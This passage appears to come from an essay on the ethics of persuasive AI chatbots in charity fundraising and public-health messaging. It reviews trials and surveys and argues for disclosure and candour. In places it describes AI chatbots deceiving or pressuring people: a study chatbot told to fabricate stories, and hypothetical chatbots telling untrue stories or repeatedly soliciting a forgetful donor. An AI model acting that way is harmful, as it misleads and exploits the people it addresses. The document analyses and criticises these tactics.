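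Disclosure therefore seems necessary in ordinary campaigns, but not sufficient. Lepoutre, who defends some useful falsehoods, denies that openness is always necessary. But that defence relies on people challenging the falsehoods publicly, which is much harder when a chatbot's identity or aim is hidden. Users of r/changemyview could dispute what a chatbot posing as a trauma counsellor said about abuse, but they had no reason to ask whether the counsellor was real.

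An organization with a good cause may still resent what it loses by disclosing its chatbot's aim. Participants who learned the aim also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, so a charity that was open could lose goodwill as well as donations, while a less scrupulous one kept both. That is a reason to make every campaign disclose the same facts, but it does not entitle the charity to money that donors would have withheld if they had known what the chatbot was for.

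### What the donation chatbot should say

The mosquito-net charity may lose less than the political campaign did, because most people already assume that a charity's texts want money. They are less likely to guess that the sender is an AI, or that it knows about their families. Its first message could read:

> Hello. I'm an AI system that raises money for this charity, and no member of staff is typing. I'll ask you for a monthly gift for mosquito nets, and I'll mostly give you reasons to say yes. I can see your past gifts and what you've told us about your family. You can reply STOP and I won't ask again, or STAFF to reach a person. My full instructions are on our website.

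In the real message, the charity would replace "this charity" with its name. The sentence about reasons to say yes warns donors to expect a one-sided case, and the sentence about their families lets them recognize a tailored appeal. "I'm here to answer your questions about malaria" would also be true, but it would leave out the purpose of the conversation.

The chatbot should repeat the main facts when it asks for the gift, and again if the donor comes back weeks later. STOP has to work the first time a donor sends it. The published instructions must be the ones the chatbot actually follows, and an outsider should be able to check this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure of purpose is only as reliable as the organization that writes it.

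Writing the disclosure would also show the charity which tactics disclosure can't make acceptable. Suppose the chatbot tells a donor that a named child will sleep without a bed net unless the donor gives. To be open about this, it would have to add that the money goes into a general fund and that the child's net doesn't depend on the donor, so the charity might as well tell the accurate story in the first place.

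## What health messaging shows about persuading and informing

An agency that is fully open about its chatbot still has to decide whether the chatbot should push people towards the healthy choice or explain the choice and leave it to them. Health agencies have faced the same decision with leaflets and posters for decades. Pushing would be easier to defend if it got many more people to quit smoking or accept a vaccine. Recent research gives less support to pushing than one might expect, and more to answering people's questions and helping them book an appointment.

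### Chatbots against leaflets

In a trial reported in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) compared a persuasive chatbot with the sort of leaflet it might replace. The trial concerned the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers. It recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not had the vaccine, as far as the parents knew. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

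Some parents chatted for at least three minutes with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had told it to encourage vaccination and given it each parent's main reason for holding back. Others spent at least three minutes reading their government's material about the vaccine, and a control group saw nothing.

Immediately afterwards, the government material raised intentions by 0.53 standard deviations compared with the control group. A chatbot writing in its usual style raised them by 0.48, and one limited to three sentences at a time raised them by 0.33. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) After 45 days, only the government material still had an effect, which had fallen to 0.17. None of the three detectably increased the number of children vaccinated, though 45 days is a short time to arrange a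 vaccination and the trial could have missed a small effect.

Knowledge of each parent's worries therefore gave the chatbot no advantage over about 600 words of standard text. This is less surprising given the political experiments, where AI was more persuasive than people mainly because it made more claims. A good leaflet already contains many claims, and the chatbot that wrote the least was also the least persuasive.

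The government material in the trial wasn't neutral. Part of the American text came from a page called "Reasons to Get Vaccinated", so the trial doesn't show that informing beats persuading. It does show that an agency can't assume a chatbot will beat its existing leaflets. Sehgal and colleagues mention an American trial in which a chatbot did beat an official brochure, but the parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and the researchers measured intentions only in the same session.

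### From intention to vaccination

Other trials tested longer or more practical programmes. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Chinese parents two weeks' access to a chatbot that answered their questions using a database checked by public health experts. In *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, Wong, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler chatbot that followed a script instead of using a language model and helped people find a vaccination centre and book an appointment. In *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot in Hong Kong based on motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people talk through their mixed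 feelings about a change.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Intentions and attitudes | Vaccination | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | 1,297 parents in three countries | Government material, or nothing | Rose at first, but no more than with government material | No detectable effect | 45 days |
| Hou and colleagues | 2,671 parents of schoolgirls in China | Usual care | No detectable effect on willingness | 7.1% vaccinated or booked, against 1.8% | End of the two weeks |
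| Wong and colleagues | 610 South Asian adults in Hong Kong | Waiting list | Rose for flu; rose only briefly for COVID-19 | Flu: 68.0% against 2.0%. COVID-19: no significant effect | Three months after the programme |
| Li and colleagues | 177 vaccine-hesitant adults in Hong Kong | Links to government websites | No significant effect on hesitancy; readiness rose | Not an outcome of the trial | Six months |

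The Chinese result is less impressive than it first looks. Of the 92 families in the chatbot group who had acted, 75 had only made an appointment. Seventeen girls had received the vaccine, against one in the comparison group. The researchers also sent parents a link to the chatbot every four days, which may have worked as a reminder. But families had to pay for the vaccine themselves, and the one most of them wanted often had a wait of six months or more.

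Parents with access to a chatbot learned more about HPV, and 49% of them consulted a health professional, compared with 18% of parents without access. The chatbot didn't make parents noticeably more willing to vaccinate, but more than 70% in both groups were already willing. Nearly nine in ten users asked it about safety or side effects. It seems to have helped parents who already leaned towards vaccination to act, largely by answering their questions.

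The estimated effect on flu vaccination in Hong Kong is so large that it warrants caution. It is also very imprecise, since the chatbot could have multiplied the vaccination rate by anything from about 9 to 137. The same chatbot had no clear effect on COVID-19 vaccination, even though participants were initially at least as willing to have that vaccine as the flu vaccine. People's stated intentions are a poor guide to what they will do, so an agency shouldn't judge its chatbot by intentions alone.

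The difficulty of the action matters too. Sehgal and colleagues describe a study in which a chatbot made people more willing to take a stool test for bowel cancer but no more willing to have a colonoscopy, which is much more unpleasant. They also cite two Chinese trials, on pneumonia vaccination and HIV self-testing, in which chatbots changed what people did. Both chatbots were part of a health service that people could use straight away. If parents are holding back because they can't get an appointment, a more frightening message won't help them.

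A warm manner may help, but the evidence is weak. The Chinese chatbot could answer as a formal "expert" or a friendlier "nurse", and parents who used the nurse were about twice as likely to get or book a vaccination. But they had chosen the nurse themselves, so they may already have differed from other parents. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, conversations that concentrated on empathy were associated with lower intentions to vaccinate, perhaps because the chatbot showed more sympathy to reluctant parents. Neither finding is a reason for an agency to let smokers think that a real nurse is texting them.

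### The evidence on smoking

Researchers know less about whether AI chatbots help people stop smoking. In a 2024 pilot trial of a chatbot called QuitBot, Bricker and colleagues reported that 63% of its users had stopped after three months, compared with 38.5% of the comparison group. But these figures cover only people who viewed the whole programme, and they may have been the most likely to quit anyway. In *Efficacy of a conversational chatbot for cigarette smoking cessation*, Bricker, Sullivan and colleagues set out a plan for a much better test, with 760 smokers in each group and a follow-up after a year.

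Studies of newer systems mostly test whether smokers will use them. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, Abroms, Wysota and colleagues (2025) gave their chatbot to 23 people, enough to find out whether it works properly but not whether it helps anyone quit. *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* found that smokers felt more ready to quit after a session than before. In *Chatting your way to quitting*, 18.6% of participants stayed off cigarettes continuously. Neither of the last two studies had a comparison group, so they can't show how many of these smokers would have made the same progress alone.

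The evidence is better that messages help people who have already stopped smoking. Medical Dialogues' *Mobile Chat Messaging Enhances Long-Term Smoking Abstinence* reports a 2026 trial with 590 recent quitters in which 33.0% of those who received chat messages had relapsed after six months, compared with 44.9% of the others. The article doesn't say whether people or software wrote the messages, so the trial may not be evidence about AI, but it supports helping smokers with a decision they have already made. Nobody has shown that an AI chatbot can talk contented smokers into quitting for good, which is what the invented health agency would be trying to do by texting every smoker on the clinics' lists.

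### What candour costs

Agencies often leave out drawbacks because they fear that mentioning them will put people off. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research teams tested whether this fear was justified.

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which different participants read vague, openly positive or openly negative statements about a vaccine. More than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to have it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to have the vaccine, and it lowered trust and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

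An agency with bad news to give therefore faces a trade-off that it can't avoid by being vague. The choice is hardest in an epidemic, when each refusal also puts other people at risk.

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, found a case where candour seemed to have no drawback. In April 2021, they gave unvaccinated British adults one of several texts about COVID-19 vaccines. One came from the National Health Service's website, encouraged vaccination and simply called the vaccines safe and effective. A balanced version presented vaccination as a personal choice, described how well the vaccines worked and how often they had side effects, acknowledged uncertainties, and corrected common misunderstandings.

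The persuasive and balanced versions led to similar intentions to get vaccinated, and people trusted them about equally on average. But those who already doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced version more, felt less angry while reading it and argued against it less in their heads. Only the most enthusiastic 14%, who hardly needed persuading, found the persuasive version slightly more trustworthy. Kerr and colleagues measured intentions, not vaccinations, so the balanced version might still have led to fewer vaccinations than the persuasive one.

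Kerr and colleagues found a different result for nuclear power. The persuasive text won more support than the balanced one, although readers trusted it less. One plausible reason is that the case for vaccination remained strong after readers learned about the side effects, while the drawbacks of nuclear power gave some readers good grounds for doubt. If so, informing works about as well as persuading when the evidence strongly favours one side, but in other cases persuasion wins extra support partly by keeping people from hearing the other side.

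This may also explain why candour lowered acceptance in one set of experiments but not in the other. Petersen and colleagues tested negative messages that drew attention to a vaccine's drawbacks, whereas the balanced text presented the drawbacks alongside the benefits. An agency can be candid about side effects while also explaining the benefits.

Candour about uncertainty can also protect an agency when results are worse than expected. In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues told 2,165 people about a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. People given a range for its safety and effectiveness were no less willing to have it than people given a single figure. When the researchers then announced results that were worse than expected but within the range, people who had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine than the others did.

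People may also trust an agency more when it shows them more of the research. In *Meta-summaries effective for improving awareness and understanding of COVID-19 vaccine safety research*, unvaccinated Americans who read summaries of many safety studies came to see the vaccines as safer. They also trusted the summaries very slightly more than a page from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

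### Does fear work?

Psychologists call messages like the one about the smoker's daughter fear appeals, and they generally work. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on a mixture of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and the researchers found no circumstances in which the appeals backfired.

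Some details are less encouraging for the agency. Fear appeals worked better when they included advice on what people could do about the danger. They also worked better for one-time actions, such as getting a vaccine, than for actions people have to repeat, such as turning down cigarettes every day for months.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, looked only at experiments that measured behaviour and varied both how threatening a message was and how able people felt to deal with the threat. Greater threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act. The agency's chatbot sends its message when cravings are strongest, often to smokers who have tried to quit and failed. Those smokers probably feel least able to quit at that time of day.

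Emotional warnings nevertheless worked better than plain text in a good trial with smokers. In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (2016), Brewer, Hall and colleagues put pictures of smoking's harms on the packs of some of their 2,149 American participants for four weeks, while the others' packs carried only text warnings. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of the text group. By the end of the trial, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for at least a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group.

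The pictures were also much bigger and more prominent than the text, so fear may not explain the whole difference. But most smokers already know that cigarettes are dangerous, and repeating it in small print adds little. The best case for frightening smokers with the truth is that an extra 2 in every 100 may have stopped for at least a week. That doesn't show that a message about a smoker's own child would work better than a picture of a diseased lung, or that either would keep people off cigarettes for a year.

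### Shame and stigma

Health messages that use shame have a worse record than those that use fear. Smokers can ease their fear by quitting, but they can ease shame without quitting, by hiding the habit or avoiding people who disapprove.

*The downside of tobacco control?* (Evans-Polce, Castaldelli-Maia and colleagues, 2015) reviews research on smokers who had come to accept society's low opinion of them. Some became keener to quit, while others felt more stressed or resisted quitting more strongly. Much of this research relies on interviews and surveys, which can't establish that stigma caused these reactions.

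Experiments on body weight give clearer evidence of harm. In *The ironic effects of weight stigma*, Major, Hunger and colleagues (2014) had young women read a news article about discrimination against overweight people or one on another subject. Among women who thought of themselves as overweight, those who read about the discrimination ate more snacks and felt less able to control their eating. Other women didn't react this way. An agency that shames people may therefore do most harm to those it is trying to help.

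A message can frighten and shame at once. "Smoking could kill you before your daughter grows up" warns of a real risk, while "What kind of parent keeps smoking?" judges the smoker. The chatbot's request to picture the daughter falls somewhere between the two, and a parent who has already failed to quit three times is likely to hear the judgement. Designers can test a line like this on a few hundred people before printing it on a poster, but a chatbot may produce a new version mid-conversation. The agency therefore needs to rule out shaming in the chatbot's instructions and check real conversations for it.

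### Two disputes from the pandemic

As Brown notes, critics have accused officials of misleading the public during the pandemic to make people behave more safely. One dispute was about masks. On 29 February 2020, Jerome Adams, the US surgeon general, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying them. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public, and that a shortage among health workers would put those workers and their communities at risk. Many people wondered why masks would protect health workers but not the general public.

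On 3 April, the CDC advised everyone to wear cloth face coverings in public places where it was hard to keep their distance. Adams explained that scientists had since learned how often people without symptoms spread the virus. In June, Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on infectious disease, told the website TheStreet that health officials had also given the earlier advice because they worried about masks running short.

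Officials who change their advice when the evidence changes have done nothing wrong, even if their first advice was mistaken. Playing down the usefulness of masks to save them for hospitals would be different, because it would mislead people for a good cause. The evidence and the shortage may both have influenced the advice, and the public could not tell how much each had mattered. Officials could have said honestly that masks might help people a little but nurses needed them far more, and asked the public not to buy them. Some people would have bought masks anyway, but officials would have had less to explain when the advice changed in April.

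The British dispute was about the use of fear. On 22 March 2020, the day before the first lockdown, the behavioural scientists who advised the government's emergency science committee listed options for getting people to keep their distance. They wrote that many people still didn't feel personally threatened, perhaps because few people like them were dying. They advised raising the sense of threat among complacent people with "hard-hitting emotional messaging".

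In the same paper, the advisers supported their advice with evidence from Hong Kong, where people who understood the risk well were more likely to keep their distance. They also said that messages must make clear what people could do to reduce the threat, as the research on fear appeals recommends. They added that ministers would have to handle social disapproval carefully to avoid scapegoating. Gavin Morgan, a psychologist in the group, later said that using fear as a means of control was unethical.

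Whether the advice was manipulative depends on whom the messages frightened. A 70-year-old who thought the virus was no worse than a cold was badly misinformed, and a frightening message could have made their beliefs more accurate. But a healthy 25-year-old who felt fairly safe was largely right. The good reason for the 25-year-old to stay at home was the danger to other people, and the government could have said so honestly. Raising that person's sense of *personal* threat meant replacing a true belief with a false one that was more useful to the government.

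It is hard to measure how much either episode reduced trust, because so much else was happening at the time. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* offers some evidence from a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% of them said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand, and 61% felt important information was missing, for example about harms and uncertainty.

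People who dislike a vaccine may blame officials for doubts they already had, so the survey can't prove that poor communication caused their scepticism. But it does suggest that when officials exaggerate the case for one vaccine, they may make it harder to persuade people to have another, even one recommended by a different agency.

### Instructions for the stop-smoking chatbot

The vaccination trials suggest that a chatbot changes behaviour most when it can arrange the next step, so the agency may gain more by connecting its chatbot to the clinic's booking system than by improving the chatbot's arguments.

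The chatbot should also be candid about the unpleasant side of quitting. Many people gain weight, most attempts fail, and the first weeks can be miserable. Some smokers will put off quitting when they hear this, as the experiments by Petersen and colleagues would predict, but those who go ahead will know that relapse is normal. If the chatbot promised that cravings fade within days, a smoker still struggling after a month may decide that it lied or, worse, that the failure is their own fault. People who had heard the range of likely outcomes beforehand took bad news about a vaccine better, and the same may be true of smokers.

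Some health agencies will be tempted to leave out part of the truth about vaping. Most experts think that vaping is much less harmful than smoking, though not harmless. An agency worried about teenagers taking up vaping might want its chatbot to say only that both are dangerous. That would be true, but a smoker who could have switched to vaping might conclude that there was no point and keep smoking. A smoker who later learned how much the risks differ would have reason to doubt the chatbot's advice about nicotine patches too. Unlike the reader of a poster, a smoker using the chatbot can also ask directly which is worse, and the chatbot must then give a straight answer or mislead someone who has asked for the truth.

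Frightening messages are harder to rule out, because true warnings seem to make some smokers quit. An agency that uses them, with the smoker's agreement, should immediately follow each one with something the smoker can do, such as calling a counsellor. When it compares them with plain reminders, it also has to count the people who stop replying. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, about 11% of the parents assigned to a chatbot started the session but never gave a final answer about their intentions, compared with 3% in the other groups.

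Suppose the agency sends plain reminders to 1,000 smokers and frightening ones to another 1,000. Of those who get plain reminders, 800 keep using the chatbot and 20% of them quit smoking, which makes 160 people. The frightening reminders drive more people away, so only 640 keep using the chatbot, but 24% of them quit smoking, which makes about 154. If the agency looked only at its remaining users, it would conclude that fear had worked better. But unless some of those who left quit smoking on their own, the frightening reminders would have helped about six fewer people quit, and the agency would have lost touch with 160 more.

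## What AI fundraising gains and what it costs in trust

A charity finds out almost at once how much money a chatbot has raised, but it may never learn how many donors the chatbot put off. Researchers have measured the gain in donations in a large experiment, while the evidence on lost donors comes mostly from surveys in which people say what they would do. The case for a forceful donation chatbot depends on both, because donors who stop giving leave less money for the same families the chatbot was supposed to help.

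### AI against professional fundraisers

The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured gifts of real money, after three that measured opinions. Each of the 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some chatted by text, typically for ten minutes, with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Others chatted with one of 18 professional canvassers, and a control group had a conversation on a neutral subject. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a British firm that raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. The researchers paid them £140 an hour, with prizes for the best.

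Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p of the £1 bonus. The AI raised it by 21.3p, which is 14.7p more per person than the canvassers. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated more.

The canvassers had to type every reply and could not paste in prepared text. They might have done better on a doorstep. Participants were also giving away a bonus they had just received, which is easier than setting up a direct debit. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered them another £1 and the same choice about donating it. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what people gave.

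This hardly matters for a one-off gift, because the charity already has the money. It matters more for the monthly gift that the invented mosquito-net charity wants, because someone persuaded in April must still want to give in September. If the donor's enthusiasm has gone by then, they may cancel, or may keep paying only because cancelling takes effort.

### Facts about what a gift achieves

The researchers gave the AI one strategy from the petition experiments, which was to present facts about impact. They call these facts "impact-efficacy" information. A chatbot raising money for mosquito nets might tell a donor what a net costs, how many people sleep under it and how long it lasts.

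Telling donors what their money does is one of the least objectionable ways to persuade them. These facts are relevant to the decision, and they would still be good reasons to donate if the donor knew why the chatbot was offering them. The experiment's result weakens the argument that charities have to use guilt or false urgency because no honest appeal would raise nearly as much. The experiment didn't compare impact facts with guilt, so a harsher script might have raised more. But a charity that wants to use one should have to show that it raises more than the plain facts do.

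An AI's instructions don't fully determine what donors experience. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on signs of seven strategies, most of which it had not been told to use. The gap was wider for planning when and how to act, and for leading people from one commitment to the next, than for giving facts about impact. But the researchers point out that people who had been won over may simply have given the AI high marks for everything. The charity would have to read some of the conversations to find out whether the AI had used those strategies.

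Impact facts can also mislead. "£5 buys a net" may be an accurate average, but it misinforms the donor if the charity already has more nets than it can hand out and will spend the next £5 on something else. The chatbot would then be making the same mistake with a number that it made with its story about the named child.

### Does a gloomy chatbot raise more?

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, tested whether a chatbot's manner affects donations. They had 360 people in Britain and the European Union talk for three minutes with "Alex", a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. Its eight versions combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive style, and rational or emotional appeals. The researchers instructed the pessimistic versions never to mention hope and to dwell on loss and death. Participants then decided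 how much of a virtual €10 to give.

The eight versions didn't differ reliably in how much they raised, and emotional appeals had no clear advantage over rational ones. Pessimistic chatbots drew slightly larger donations than optimistic ones, though the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. The pessimistic ones also left people in a worse mood, and people trusted them less and thought them less competent.

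This is odd, because people who trusted their chatbot more tended to give more. Genç and colleagues suggest that some participants gave to relieve the bad mood the chatbot had put them in, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a charity that judged its chatbot by each day's donations would choose the gloomy version and lose trust later. The evidence is thin, because the money wasn't real and every participant talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether any version raised more than no chatbot at all.

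The chatbots' instructions also told them to "fabricate realistic data/stories". That suited a fictional charity, but a real charity that used the same instruction would be deceiving its donors. It should instead give the chatbot its actual figures and forbid it to supply others.

A field experiment with real donations gives another reason not to judge an appeal by its first results. In 2017, Save the Children advertised on Facebook in randomly chosen German postcodes, using either a video meant to arouse empathy or one about how effective the charity was. *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?* (Adena and Hager, 2024) reports that the empathy video got more clicks and seemed to bring in more money during the two-week campaign, but that by the end of the year there was no clear difference between the two videos.

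### What people say about AI appeals

British people mostly dislike charities using AI to ask them for money. In November 2026, YouGov asked 2,097 UK adults about various uses. Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026) reports that 59% found it unacceptable to use AI to personalize appeals based on someone's past gifts, while 14% found it acceptable. AI-made fictional stories or images of the kind of people a charity helps drew objections from 69%, and 45% opposed chatbots that help answer enquiries. The most popular use in YouGov's *Bots for good?* was summarizing research, which 42% accepted.

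The hypothetical donation chatbot combines the two practices that people disliked most, because it uses past gifts to personalize its appeal and tells an untrue story. However, none of the uses in that coverage was a chatbot that asks for money.

American donors are also wary. *Donor Perceptions of AI* (Chappell and Koshy, 2026) surveyed 1,020 of them in September 2026. 32.3% said they would be less likely to give if a charity announced that it was using AI, and 11.0% said they would be more likely. Familiarity doesn't seem to be reducing this resistance. The share of donors who call themselves very familiar with AI rose from 31.6% in 2024 to 49.7% in 2026, while the share who would be less likely to give hardly changed.

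The donors' most common worry was bots that charities portray as humans, which 70.2% selected. Only 36.1% were concerned about AI support chatbots. In the Save the Children experiment, the researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was a person or an AI. They therefore measured the AI's advantage under conditions fairly close to those donors most dislike, and an openly labelled chatbot might raise less. Genç and colleagues cite an older experiment in which chatbots raised more when people took them for human. In the political persuasion experiments, however, AI labels made little difference.

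Chappell and Koshy both work in the fundraising industry. Virtuous (2025), which sells fundraising software, announced hiring Chappell as chief AI officer. Indiana University's *Cherian Koshy* describes Koshy as a vice president of the technology firm Kindsight and treasurer of the global board of the Association of Fundraising Professionals. They paid for the survey themselves, and Fundraising.AI, an industry group that Chappell founded, distributes it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Do Donors Feel About A.I.?*. People who sell AI tools to charities have more reason to play down donors' unease than to exaggerate it, which makes the main finding more believable. Their advice that charities can earn trust through openness and human review deserves more caution, because it suits their business.

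### Would donors really leave?

Both surveys measure stated views. Someone who tells a pollster that AI appeals are unacceptable may still donate after receiving one, just as people who say they intend to vaccinate a child often don't.

In a survey of 1,626 British charity supporters for the digital agency Manifesto, 34% said they had considered stopping their support because messages felt guilt-heavy or pushy, according to Civil Society's *Third of charity supporters consider stopping due to pushy messages, research finds* (2026). But lapsed supporters most often said they had stopped because they couldn't afford to give. Pushy messages may annoy many more people than they drive away, although some lapsed supporters may have said they couldn't afford it because they would rather not complain.

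Some donors will give to an AI that identifies itself, as they did to the fundraising avatar described by The Chronicle of Philanthropy. But the figures come from the avatar's users and maker, with no comparison group, so they don't show how much those donors would have given anyway or how many others the avatar put off.

Explaining why a charity uses AI may matter too. *1 Fundraising finding*, from the fundraising firm MarketSmart, summarizes research by Zhao, Zhou and Chen, who found that donors become less engaged when a charity reveals its use of AI, unless it says why. MarketSmart suggests giving concrete reasons such as lower costs or faster help.

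If donors disapproved of a chatbot but all kept giving, a charity concerned only with results might ignore their disapproval. Under rights balancing it could not, because undue pressure counts against a charity whether or not the donor leaves. The surveys are better evidence of what donors think charities owe them than of what donors will do.

### How many donors can a charity afford to lose?

If a charity replaced its canvassers with a chatbot for 10,000 conversations and gained the extra 14.7p each time, it would raise an additional £1,470. Assuming a regular donor gives £120 a year, losing 13 of them for a year would cost the charity £1,560, more than it gained.

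The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one of them.

| Assumption | Gain from 10,000 conversations | Value of each lost donor | Losses that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | £1,470 | £120 | 13 donors |
| The charity had no canvassers, so the chatbot adds 21.3p | £2,130 | £120 | 18 donors |
| Each lost donor would have stayed for five years | £1,470 | £600 | 3 donors |
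| Each lost donor would have given £36.50, the average for AppcoUK's Save the Children donors | £1,470 | £36.50 | 41 donors |
| Half of the gain would have gone to equally good charities | £735 | £120 | 7 donors |
| People have £10 to give, and the gain grows in proportion | £14,700 | £120 | 123 donors |

The last row is probably generous. In the first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also let participants donate part of a bonus that varied from 50p to £4. The conversations raised donations by only 8p on average, and by only 12p among people with £2 or £4 to give. But the conversations were mostly aimed at winning signatures, so a fundraising chatbot might raise more.

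Thirteen donors is very few compared with the numbers in the surveys. If a charity had 10,000 regular donors who felt as Chappell and Koshy's respondents did, about 3,230 of them would say that AI made them less likely to give. The charity would lose its £1,470 if one in 250 of them acted on it. Some of the 1,100 who would say AI made them more likely to give might make up for this, but the charity can't count on it.

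The calculation looks bad for AI partly because participants had only £1 to give. A charity that asks for monthly gifts should compare the regular donors it gains with those it loses. If the chatbot signs up 50 more regular donors than the canvassers would have, and they are as loyal as the ones it drives away, the charity can lose up to 50 without being worse off. The Save the Children experiment doesn't show how many regular donors the chatbot would sign up.

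The charity could try to measure the loss by using the chatbot with a random half of its donors. But suppose it has 10,000 donors and 20% of them normally cancel each year. It would expect about 1,000 cancellations in each half, and chance alone would make the two halves differ by more than 50 about one time in five. A small charity could therefore lose several times as many donors as it can safely lose and be unable to tell that the chatbot was responsible.

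### What the sum leaves out

The largest omission may be wages. Ten thousand ten-minute conversations take a canvasser about 1,670 hours, which would cost roughly £25,000 at an assumed £15 an hour. A charity that replaced its canvassers would save far more than the £1,470, even after paying for the model, and could lose about 200 regular donors before it was worse off. This saving is the best financial argument for the chatbot, and it doesn't depend on forceful tactics, because a gentle chatbot costs no more to run than a pushy one.

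The sum also counts as a gain any money that would otherwise have gone to other charities. Adena and Hager looked for this effect in their German experiment. The Facebook videos raised about €18 a day per million inhabitants for Save the Children, or €1.45 for every euro spent. Over the same period, 23 charities that do similar work seem to have lost between €25 and €59 a day per million inhabitants. By these estimates, other charities lost more than the campaign raised, but the margins of error are wide enough to include no loss.

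*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022), by contrast, found that major fundraising appeals increased giving to the charity that made the appeal, without a later drop. Donors also gave to other charities sooner than they otherwise would have, and gave them correspondingly less afterwards. But these donors held special accounts for charitable giving, as Adena and Hager note, so they may not behave like someone who gets a text from a chatbot.

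In the petition experiments, a conversation could redirect money. In the first experiment, participants could leave what they had raised with the organization behind the petition or switch it to GiveWell, an independent evaluator of charities. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were 11.3 percentage points more likely to stay with the organization after a persuasive conversation. In the second experiment, the chatbots raised the share who chose the petition's organization by 6.1 percentage points. Anyone who defends persuasive fundraising on consequentialist grounds has to say which charity would have used the money better, and a chatbot that argues for one charity won't help the donor decide that.

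The Save the Children experiment measured what happens when one charity asks. If every charity had an equally persuasive chatbot, displacement would probably increase. The chatbots might mostly take donors from one another, while everyone received more appeals. In a 2026 survey of 3,000 people by the research agency Vision One, 66% of the British public already felt overwhelmed by charity appeals, according to Civil Society's *Two-thirds of general public ‘overwhelmed’ by charity appeals, survey finds* (2026).

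Finally, the sum counts every pound as equally welcome. A widower with early dementia might enjoy the chatbot's company and agree to £10 a month on three separate evenings, having forgotten the earlier ones. The charity's accounts would show a gain of £360 a year. He would be unlikely to cancel, so if the charity judged its chatbot by cancellations, he would look like one of its most satisfied supporters. The charity could guard against this by having staff ring anyone whose giving through the chatbot suddenly rises well above what they gave before.

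## Who decides that a cause is good?

Hardly anyone disputes that mosquito nets do good, but many other campaigns have sincere opponents. A rule that lets good causes persuade the public more forcefully therefore requires someone to decide which side may use it.

In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested ten real petitions, all from charities and advocacy groups, and none from those groups' opponents. The table pairs three of the petitions with invented opponents.

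| Real petition | Who runs it | Invented opponents | What the opponents might sincerely believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| End suffering for mother pigs | Compassion in World Farming | Pig farmers who keep sows in crates | Crates stop sows from crushing their piglets |
| Oppose facial recognition | Liberty | Victims of violent crime | The police would catch attackers sooner |
| Lift the ban on work for people seeking asylum | Refugee Action | A group that wants to keep the ban | More people would risk dangerous journeys if it ended |

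In the first experiment, the chatbots' effect on signing was fairly consistent across eight petitions on very different subjects, so chatbots given the same instructions would probably win signatures for opponents of those causes too.

### The symmetry argument

Anyone who gives good causes permission to manipulate people must also say who decides which causes are good. Usually the campaign decides, because nobody else reads its chatbot's instructions before the first text goes out. The symmetry argument builds on this:

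1. A campaign can act only on its own view of whether its cause is good.
2. Nearly every campaign sincerely believes that its cause is good.
3. If good causes may manipulate people, nearly every campaign will therefore think that it may, including campaigns on opposite sides.
4. So anyone who proposes the permission has to judge it by what happens when all of them use it.
5. On contested questions, that is worse than if none of them did.
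6. On contested questions, then, nobody should have the permission.

The argument doesn't assume that both sides are equally right. If two campaigns contradict each other, at least one is wrong. If every campaign has one such opponent, at least half of the campaigns that use the permission serve a mistaken cause.

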